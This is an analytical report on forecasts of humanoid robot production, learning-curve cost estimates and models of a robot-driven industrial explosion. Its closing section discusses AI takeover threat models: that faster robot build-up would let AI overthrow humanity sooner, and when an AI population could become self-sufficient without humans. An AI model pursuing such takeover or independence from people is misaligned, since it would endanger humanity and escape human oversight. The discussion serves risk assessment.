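Growth has slowed only a little since then. Eastmoney's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Pass 16,000 in the Third Quarter* (2026) reports Counterpoint's latest count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. If the fourth quarter matches the third, makers will ship about 54,000 in 2026, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

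However, most humanoids are still bought for uses other than factory or warehouse work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, research and data collection took over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year, while manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. According to Eastmoney, most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

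### Wartime production as a guide

Denain and Rivière estimate how much faster output could grow after a sudden jump in demand from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to forecast from. They compare the yearly growth factor of output before and after the jump in each case. A factor of 2 means output doubled every year.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
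|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratios. Rubber started from almost nothing. The drone figure is surprisingly low for an industry that grew from small workshops to making more than 2 million drones a year. It is close to the growth rate of the whole drone market, so it may include civilian models.

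Denain and Rivière then suppose that a demand shock hits at the end of 2027, when robots become able to do a large share of manual work and money is no longer a constraint. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months, so output grows 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this yearly factor by 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.5 and 5.5. Over three years, output would grow 44-fold to 170-fold, to between 9 and 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

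This method multiplies an uncertain growth rate. If output were only doubling every year before the shock, the same steps would give 4 to 17 million humanoids. Wartime governments could also order whole industries to change what they made, which is unlikely to happen for robots. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any wartime programme did.

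### Factories

Building new factories delays any increase in output. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a humanoid factory in China if funding is not a constraint. Most Western countries need two years or more to build a new factory. Converting an existing car plant in the West is faster than building a new one. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

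The forecast bases its estimate of factory space on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' American factory, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. It assumes that RoboFab can make 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, the equivalent of 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

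RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, however, so its actual density is 12 to 40 times lower than the study assumes. The assumed density is similar to that of car plants, which makes it plausible for a mature factory, but no humanoid maker has demonstrated it. The staffing estimate may also be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at that number per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but even 800,000 would not be an obstacle for a country the size of China.

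### Reducers and other parts

The study also calculates how many humanoids the world could build if robot makers bought the entire current output of each part:

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
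| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Reducers would limit production first, while cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not limit it. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 of the humanoids in the study, which use six each. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for the same number of robots at four each. Other industries will keep buying reducers, so the real limit is lower than the one in the table, though still several times the output expected for 2026.

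Reducer makers can expand because they work to tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, and do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. After a shock, they think output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold and supply 5 to 15 million.

Shortages of the machines that make parts can also limit production. Du and Isayama (2024), in *Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs report, describe this problem for planetary roller screws. Each piece takes an hour or more to make. About 95% of the precision grinding equipment came from outside China, mainly from Japan and Europe, and some of those countries restrict exports of the best machines. If a humanoid used ten screws at an hour each, making 5 million humanoids a year would need more than 6,000 grinding machines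 running almost around the clock. A cheaper process could remove this limit. Du and Isayama note that the cost of one simpler type of screw fell sharply when makers switched from cutting it with electric sparks to ordinary machining.

Suppliers must also believe the orders will come. Roland Berger found them hesitant to invest in new capacity, and reported that most firms supplying the makers of robot assemblies were still testing parts and needed at least one to two years to reach mass production.

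### The range for 2030

Given these limits, Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids a year the world could be making by the end of 2030, three years after the assumed shock. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. These figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production.

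The forecast depends on the shock happening, and the study does not estimate how likely that is. Production of four-legged robots would grow more easily, to a central estimate of 8 to 15 million a year, because they need fewer reducers and already sell in larger numbers. If they could do some of the jobs that employers want humanoids for, part of the demand for humanoids would go to them.

### Todd's billion robots

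Todd reaches a far higher number by assuming that car factories are converted to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If half of that capacity went into 80 kg robots, it would produce about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that reaching that rate might take less than five years.

Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid needs about as much factory floor space as a car. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would produce about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Production lines for such small machines could become denser, but a humanoid has many more joints to assemble and test than its weight suggests.

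The pace is also much faster than any in the wartime table. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means multiplying output by ten every year. If output grew 4.47-fold a year, as American tank production did, it would take almost eight years. Todd also gives a slower case, in which makers cannot use car factories and output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. That would take 17 years. At 30% growth a year, which Todd treats as a lower bound, it would take 44 years.

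A reader with a manufacturer's view objected under Todd's post that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and stops when one of them runs out of a part such as a memory chip. The reader compared the precision needed in a robot's joints to that of surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which workers largely build by hand. Each robot would also need calibration and a trial run before it left the factory. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

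Some of this already looks too pessimistic. The reader imagined a robot with 240 independent movements, several times as many as most humanoids have. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, as many as the whole world had built by the end of 2025. Testing does not look like a serious limit either. If each robot spent a full day on a test stand, testing 10 million a year would require about 27,000 stands.

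The point about suppliers is stronger. Building a billion humanoids a year with 22 reducers each would take 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times current annual output. Converted car plants do not make precision reducers. Todd's figure is therefore better read as an estimate of the metal and assembly labour the car industry could supply than as a forecast of finished robots.

### What analysts forecast

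Analysts mostly forecast demand, and they count different things. Du and Isayama supported their estimate by assuming that humanoids replace 5% to 15% of workers in car factories and dangerous jobs, and their Goldman Sachs report warns that the bank may do business with the companies it covers. Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026) gives the bank's newer short-term figures. Morgan Stanley's forecast, in The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026), counts only robots that Chinese firms sell to others, not prototypes or robots the firms use themselves.

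IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) starts from more than 18,000 shipments in 2025 and assumes growth of nearly 95% a year. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gives a more cautious forecast, in which commercial demand does not take off until 2032 because the AI, safety rules and hardware durability all need work. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* reports that the research firm IDTechEx counts robots for carmaking, logistics and homes. *Goldman Sachs* (Equity research, 2026), an investor feed's notes on a call, gives the parts maker Schaeffler's outlook.

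| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in Du and Isayama | January 2024 | 1.4 million in 2035; 1 million in 2031 in the optimistic case |
| Goldman Sachs, in Deep News | February 2026 | 51,000 in 2026; 76,000 in 2027 |
| IDC | April 2026 | Over 510,000 in 2030 |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | Over 700,000 in 2035 |
| Morgan Stanley, in The Next Web (China only) | June 2026 | 50,000 in 2026; 446,000 in 2030 |
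| Schaeffler, in Equity research | July 2026 | 1 million in 2030 |
| Counterpoint Research | August 2026 | Over 50,000 in 2026 |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | 1 to 3 million in 2030; 10 to 30 million in 2035 |
| IDTechEx, in EMSNow | Undated | About 1.8 million in 2036 |

The forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of about six, and those for 2035 by more than forty. Bain's forecast of 6 million for 2035 is roughly in the middle of that range.

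Morgan Stanley expects 1 billion humanoids to be in use by 2050, about 302 million of them in China, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060, Fortune (2026) reports. If a robot lasts five years, as Du and Isayama assume, replacing worn-out robots would take 200 million new ones a year in Morgan Stanley's forecast and 600 million in Bank of America's. Roland Berger's optimistic scenario for 2050 is also 200 million a year.

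### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent short-term forecasts have been too low. Morgan Stanley first forecast 14,000 Chinese humanoids for 2026, then raised this to 28,000 in January and 50,000 by June. Goldman Sachs's 51,000 and Counterpoint's 50,000 for the world in 2026 also look slightly low, since 38,000 had shipped by the end of September. In January, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) predicted that the cumulative total would pass 100,000 by 2027. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, it will do so in the second quarter of 2027.

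Forecasts of how the robots would be used have been less accurate. The same Counterpoint Research forecast put logistics, manufacturing and carmaking at 72% of installations in 2027, but manufacturing and logistics accounted for only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Goldman Sachs had expected humanoids to make economic sense in factories between 2025 and 2028, and in January 2024 Du and Isayama brought this forward to 2024–2027. Their calculation assumed that a humanoid would do twice as much work as a person, but robots on trial in Chinese factories have often done less than half as much as one. Analysts underestimated how many people would buy a humanoid that could not yet do a worker's job.

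American firms have fallen short of their targets. Agility makes at most 500 humanoids a year, a twentieth of the output planned for its RoboFab factory. Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of the 16,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted as installed in 2025, or about 800. Elon Musk had aimed to have 1,000 or a few thousand at work that year, according to a comment on the forecasting site Metaculus. Tesla does not plan to sell its humanoid to the public before the end of 2027, according to The Next Web. The Chinese firm UBTech, in contrast, has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about a thousand humanoids in the first half of the year, so it would have to deliver most of the 5,000 in the second half.

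In June 2025, 151 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines probability estimates from the public, gave Tesla a 10% chance of building 1,000 identical humanoids before 2028. That looks low given Tesla's output in 2025, but the question requires robots that work without direct human control, which is harder to establish than how many were built.

Denain and Rivière also published a set of robotics questions with Metaculus. Forecasters give an 80% chance that some state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031, and expect Chinese firms to supply 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. They also expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house unaided by August 2032. If that is roughly when robots become able to do most manual work, the demand shock will come several years later than the study supposes.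 But only 16 people answered the question about houses, and 11 answered the one about reducers.

Small groups can produce inconsistent estimates. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for household work before 2031. IDC's growth rate implies only about 1 million for all purposes by then.

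Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is a forecasting question about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Forecasters raised their estimated probability from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Several humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the remaining doubt is mostly about what the robot can learn.

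### Volume and cost together

A learning curve can convert these production estimates into unit costs. If output rises from 54,000 in 2026 to 3 million in 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a shock, cumulative production would grow from about 20,000 at the end of 2025 to nearly 5 million, which is eight doublings. Unit cost would then fall to 56% of its starting level at a 7% learning rate, 36% at 12% and 17% at 20%. The 7% rate comes from Unitree's unit costs, the 12% rate from Roland Berger's parts forecast and the 20% rate from Todd.

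The table applies these rates to a humanoid whose parts cost $50,000 (Schaeffler's figure for 2025) and varies the volume tenfold in each direction.

| Cumulative production | 7% learning rate | 12% learning rate | 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $35,700 | $27,600 | $17,700 |
| 5 million | $28,000 | $18,100 | $8,500 |
| 50 million | $22,000 | $11,800 | $4,000 |

Half a million humanoids is about half the total that IDC's forecast implies for the end of 2030. Fifty million humanoids is between the totals that Roland Berger's two scenarios imply for the end of 2035.

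The forecast cost of a humanoid depends more on the learning rate than on the number built. At 5 million robots, the cost at a 7% learning rate is 3.3 times the cost at 20%. A tenfold change in volume changes the cost by a factor of only 1.3 at a 7% rate, 1.5 at 12% and 2.1 at 20%. At the 12% rate, a forecaster would have to misjudge cumulative production by a factor of almost 700 to get the cost wrong by a factor of 3.3. Another two years of reliable unit cost data would therefore improve a cost forecast more than a better production forecast would.

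The volume forecast mainly determines when a given cost is reached. If output grows at IDC's 95% a year, cumulative production reaches 5 million in 2033 instead of 2030, and the cost in the middle row of the table is reached three years later.

Schaeffler expects yearly humanoid sales to rise thirtyfold between 2025 and 2030 while the cost of parts per robot falls from $50,000 to $33,000, according to equity research. A thirtyfold rise is about five doublings, so the implied learning rate is 8%, close to the one in Unitree's accounts. Schaeffler sells these parts, so it has a reason to expect prices to stay high, but it is planning for a million robots a year without assuming that they will become cheap.

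The rows and columns of the table are linked, because buyers respond to price. Guotai Securities' limit of 160,000 yuan for a Chinese factory is about $23,500. At a 7% learning rate, the parts alone would cost more than that until makers had built about 27 million robots. Chinese factories would have little reason to buy robots before then, although employers in countries with higher wages might buy them. At a 20% rate, the parts cost less than $23,500 well before the first 500,000 robots. High volume is therefore more likely if costs fall steeply. This makes the plausible range of costs wider than any single row or column suggests, from about $36,000 for a robot that sells in small numbers to about $4,000 for one that sells in tens of millions.

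## Growth models in which robots build robots

Denain and Rivière's forecast of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year assumes that people build and run the factories. If robots did that work too, each new robot would add to the capacity for making more, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this process in Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion, which they call a rough research note. They say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

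### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before manual work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Developers can also run millions of copies of a finished AI model at once, whereas building millions of humanoids would take years, even with a perfect design.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for instance through phones that follow their work by camera and microphone and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms by bringing both closer to the best. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double output again by moving into manual work. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate counts only labour, though, and ten times the output would also take far more machines and materials.

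In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories makes parts for the machines that make other parts, until the whole network can reproduce without any single robot copying itself. Many of the robots might be humanoids at first, because most equipment suits human bodies, but specialised machines would later do better.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger structures. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

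### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the second stage by the robot doubling time, the time it takes the world's stock of robots to double. The latest doubling took six years. They estimate in two ways how long a doubling would take once AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One essay models the economy's machinery as a factory that makes factories. If a $1 billion factory makes $1 billion of new factories a year, the stock of factories doubles in a year. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the essay mistakenly prints billions), which implies a doubling time of about two years. Running the factories day and night under capable AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

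The other estimate is how long a humanoid takes to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, if AI made it as skilled as the best workers. At $100,000 each, robots would pay for themselves in five months. But rapid growth needs new factories, which would have to repay their cost within one doubling time instead of a decade. That lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, but savings on human engineers and managers shorten it again to about one.

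Davidson and Hadshar give this second estimate less weight. It also assumes that an hour of manual work is worth $20, which is true only while such work is scarce. They do not discuss that millions of robots would lower this value and lengthen the payback time. In the main text of their essay, they estimate that the first doubling would take around a year, but in the appendix their final estimate is "a few years".

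### How learning speeds up the doublings

If robot technology never improved, the stock would keep doubling at a constant rate. If learning made robots and factories twice as cheap to build, the same stock could produce twice as many new ones, and the doubling time would halve. Suppose that this happens after every k doublings, starting from a doubling time of T. The first k doublings take kT years, the next k take half as long, and so on:

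kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT

If T is one year and k is three, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within six years, so growth must hit physical limits before then.

Costs fall a little with every doubling, rather than halving suddenly after three. If r is the learning rate, each doubling takes (1 − r) times as long as the one before, and the total is

T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T/r

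A k of three corresponds to a learning rate of 21%, so on this version the run takes 4.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collect values of k from other sectors. The last two columns below convert each value into a learning rate and the length of the run, 2kT, when T is one year.

| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost (k) | Learning rate | Length of the run |
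|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | 2–20 years |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | 2–5 years |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | 4–20 years |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | 4–10 years |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | 4–20 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 6 years |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% | 5 months |
| Robots, from ARK Invest | 1 | 50% | 2 years |

They conclude that the robot stock will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy count doublings of research spending, not of units made, so using them for robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the stock does. The robot figure comes from ARK, which published no raw data.

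The learning rates found for humanoids so far give longer times. If the first doubling time, T, is one year, T/r is 5 years at Todd's 20%, about 8 at the 12% implied by Roland Berger's parts forecast and about 14 at Unitree's 7%. The learning rate matters less at the start. A thousandfold increase in robots would take ten years with no learning, 7.4 years at 7% and 4.5 years at 20%. An error in T matters at least as much, because all these figures triple if the first doubling takes three years instead of one.

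Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They put the largest possible stock at 100 trillion robots, assuming that robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and 100 watts each. Reaching that stock from 100,000 robots would take about 30 doublings. Before the stock reached this limit, the doubling time would fall to hours if k were three, or to about six days if k were five.

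### Whether smarter machines would learn faster

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected in the essay's online discussion that Wright's law should depend on who is doing the learning. A superintelligent AI would need fewer experiments and less practice than human engineers, so its costs should fall more with each doubling.

Davidson replied that such an AI might learn ten times as much from every robot, but that this would be a one-time gain. If people would reach a one-month doubling time after building 100 billion robots, the AI would reach it after 10 billion, and from then on costs would fall at the old rate. The slope would be steeper only if the AI's advantage kept growing, from ten times as much learning per robot to more than a thousand, and Davidson saw no reason why it would.

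Kokotajlo answered that an advantage keeps growing when the weaker learner gets stuck. For example, a group of ten-year-olds with rich parents might never build a working robot, however many they tried. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that works the first time, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that people might reach a plateau that AI would pass, and that a very large gain, perhaps 10,000-fold, could arrive gradually enough to look like a steeper learning curve.

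The two views can imply similar timelines. A jump to ten times the experience equals 3.3 extra doublings of cumulative production, which cuts costs by 52% at a 20% learning rate. The doubling time would drop at once from a year to just under six months, and T/r from 5 years to 2.4. If the learning rate instead rose to 40% with no jump, T/r would be 2.5 years. After ten doublings, however, the doubling time would be 19 days with the jump and 2 days with the steeper curve. By then, the time needed to construct buildings would matter more than either the jump or the steeper curve.

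Research explains over half of the fall in solar and battery costs, and AI could do research without waiting for more robots to be built. Part of any speed-up would then depend on time rather than on production, which neither view of the curve accounts for.

### Binder's calculation from input-output tables

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a doubling time of about a year without any learning. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Everything else stays as it was in the United States in 2017. The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of posts, gives the details:

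1. For each of about 400 industries, find the goods that it uses up to make a dollar of output. Steelmaking, for example, uses ore, coal and electricity.
2. Find the buildings and machines that each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output, and how fast they wear out.
3. Remove the workers, and add the robots and computers that would replace them.
4. Set household consumption to zero, so that all output goes into production and new capacity.
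5. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest while each still makes enough to supply the others.

In symbols, the last step finds the largest growth rate g for which

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the materials used per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and K the buildings and machines required. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve this problem.

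In a model with a single industry, the growth rate is the yearly output spent on new machinery divided by the stock of machinery. Suppose the industry needs 80 cents of machinery for each dollar of yearly output, and uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts to produce that dollar. The remaining 50 cents buys new machinery, so the industry grows at 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 a year, and doubles in 1.1 years.

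The results for the US economy depend on how intensively factories run and on what the robots and computers cost. The middle row assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces about four workers because it works around the clock.

| Cost of replacing labour | Doubling time at 2017 operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| $30,000 robots and a central estimate of computing needs | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
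| Ten times as much for both | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in these costs slows growth by about 40%, so Binder's conclusion that it would not significantly affect growth is too strong. But the economy would still double in about two years, whereas it now takes decades.

Other corrections lengthen the time further. Binder doubles the cost of mining and fossil fuels and adds an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which gives 1.2 years with plants running day and night. If people also consumed a plausible share of the output, the time would be about 2.2 years. The same method gives 1.8 years for Germany and 1.3 for the average rich country. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

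These speeds apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition from today's economy, which makes too few of the goods used to make other goods. Electricity and other utilities, the slowest essential sector to expand, take about four years to double and about two more to double again. With plants running day and night, there are 20 million robots by about the fourth year, roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's forecast after a demand shock. These results assume that living standards stay constant and that a planner directs every dollar of investment to the best place, which real investors would not manage.

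In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how much faster growth could be if factories no longer needed offices, used cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and went back to older methods that needed more workers and less equipment. With these changes, the estimated doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder describes them as a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties. As growth speeds up, the months spent building a factory hold it back more, so each further improvement helps less.

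### What remains for Wright's law to decide

Robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Even if learning made robots and computers free, the doubling time would fall only from 0.88 to 0.81 years. The acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar describe therefore cannot come from cheaper robots alone. It would also need cheaper machine tools, steel, buildings and power stations, which make up most of what the economy has to copy. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could stall if any type of capital has a low learning rate. Construction is a likely bottleneck, as it was for wind farms.

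Energy sets a similar limit. An economy that runs on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels repay the energy used to make them, as Binder explains in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder estimates that an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil. Switching to solar power with batteries, at the prices expected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years.

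The robot learning curve matters more at the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies control and cost as the main barriers to capable robots, and expects a gradual start because people would have to help build the first ones. The table shows how long a robot would take to earn back its price if it worked every hour of the year, as fast as a person and without supervision. It uses two hourly wages, Binder's figure of $30 and a Chinese factory worker's $4.70.

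| Robot price | Payback at $30 an hour | Payback at $4.70 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| $100,000 | 5 months | 2.4 years |
| $300,000 | 14 months | 7.3 years |

A robot that works at half speed takes twice as long to pay for itself. At $100,000, it would do so within a year in the United States but would need almost five years in China, about as long as a robot might last. A tenfold difference in price changes Binder's growth rate by less than half, but it can determine whether Chinese factories buy robots at all.

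Once they do, the learning rate matters less again. Going from 20,000 humanoids to the 20 million in Binder's fourth year takes ten doublings. Even at Unitree's 7% learning rate, that would bring Schaeffler's $50,000 of parts down to about $24,000, below the price that Binder assumes. The learning rate could matter more if a robot needs much more complex hands to replace a worker.

### Tasks that stay with people

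The main economic objection is that production is only as fast as its slowest essential task. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which plenty of one task cannot make up for a lack of another, and they call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". After fitting the model to US data, they find that automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. Even in the version where machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, the next 75 years look much the same. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated.

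Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines can move to the tasks that remain. If one task in 20 still needed people, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take four to nine years at one to two years per doubling. If one task in five needed people, output could double only 2.3 times before reaching that limit. The reply also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks, which is doubtful if those tasks are toolmaking or repairing chip factories.

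Binder starts from the day machines can do everything, while Jones and Tonetti let automation spread at a pace based on past trends. Several economists agree with Binder about what follows full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that a tenfold acceleration is possible only with full automation, because any work still left to humans would limit output.

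Two other papers identify work that might stay with people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour stays necessary if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, or too expensive given limited computing power. The model assumes that such tasks exist. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck is checking the machines' work, so if 1% of the work is essential human oversight, it could hold back the other 99%. Supervision already limits savings from today's humanoids in the same way.

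### Adoption, regulation and money

Firms may also be slow to adopt robots that work. Deloitte notes that yearly sales of industrial robots have been flat at roughly 500,000 since 2021. Those machines mostly repeat programmed movements, so their sales are weak evidence about robots that could take instructions like a new employee. Binder expects slow adoption to delay the explosion by a few years at most, and considers that small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

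Binder makes a similar argument about regulation. A state that bans the robots would lose the factories to its neighbours, and a worldwide ban would have to hold in every country despite the prospect of enormous profits. This is a good reason to doubt a permanent ban, but a weaker reason to expect growth at full speed. Factories need land, permits and grid connections even where they are welcome, and a two-year delay for each building would lengthen the doubling time in Binder's model from about 0.9 to 1.4 years.

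Building more robots also requires financing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines breakaway as the point at which saving from the income of machines and AI can finance further automation. Until then, part of the money comes from workers' savings, which fast automation could shrink by cutting wages. Robots might therefore be technically able to copy themselves before the process could finance itself. The paper derives the condition for breakaway but does not estimate when it would occur.

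Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also raised the question of demand. One asked who would buy a car every other day, and others answered that governments and companies could keep expanding to compete with one another, whatever households wanted. Another reader thought that advanced chip-making could hold back growth because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder considered this unlikely because chips are a small part of the total, but had not studied it in detail. Binder also conceded that growth could slow greatly until costs fell if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as the estimate assumes.

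All these growth rates depend on AI that can do essentially everything people can. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that, and that attempts to automate Binder's own job had failed. Binder expects that such an AI could also run robots, because remote work such as engineering and animation already requires spatial reasoning and fast control. People have also done skilled work with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. But employers used those arms only where a person could not go, which suggests that they were slower or more expensive than human hands. A reader responding to Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is.

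## What a faster robot build-up would change about AI risk

An AI system that could do all office work would still need people to keep its computers running, unless it also had machines that could repair power lines and make chips. Davidson and Hadshar argue in a Forethought essay that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. They also think a leading country could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. How fast robots get cheaper affects both claims, but one much more than the other.

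### Dependence on people

People mine the quartz for chips, run the chip factories and repair the power grid, so an AI system with goals of its own would have a practical reason to keep people alive and working. Robots that could do these jobs would weaken that reason.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. At first its robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres. Later they would also have to mine quartz and make chips, because better software can fit only so many copies on the same hardware. An AI that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency would destroy itself too.

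No industry can run without people yet. Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that tractors and combine harvesters do not farm by themselves, so if nobody could do farm work, people would starve, just as their ancestors would have.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, disagree about when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. Cotra suspects that robots mainly lack good control software, and thousands of robots that could run better software are already available. Lee thinks their bodies also fall short, especially their hands and their durability.

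Neither treats cost as the main obstacle. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but says the time needed to fix errors is not predictable. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, yet it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Poor durability can also cancel out growth in production. Maintaining a stock of 4 million robots takes 800,000 replacements a year if each robot lasts five years, and 4 million if each lasts only one.

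Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run the supply chain. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work because chip factories cannot keep up with demand, and that a capable AI could learn much of the rest by trial and error.

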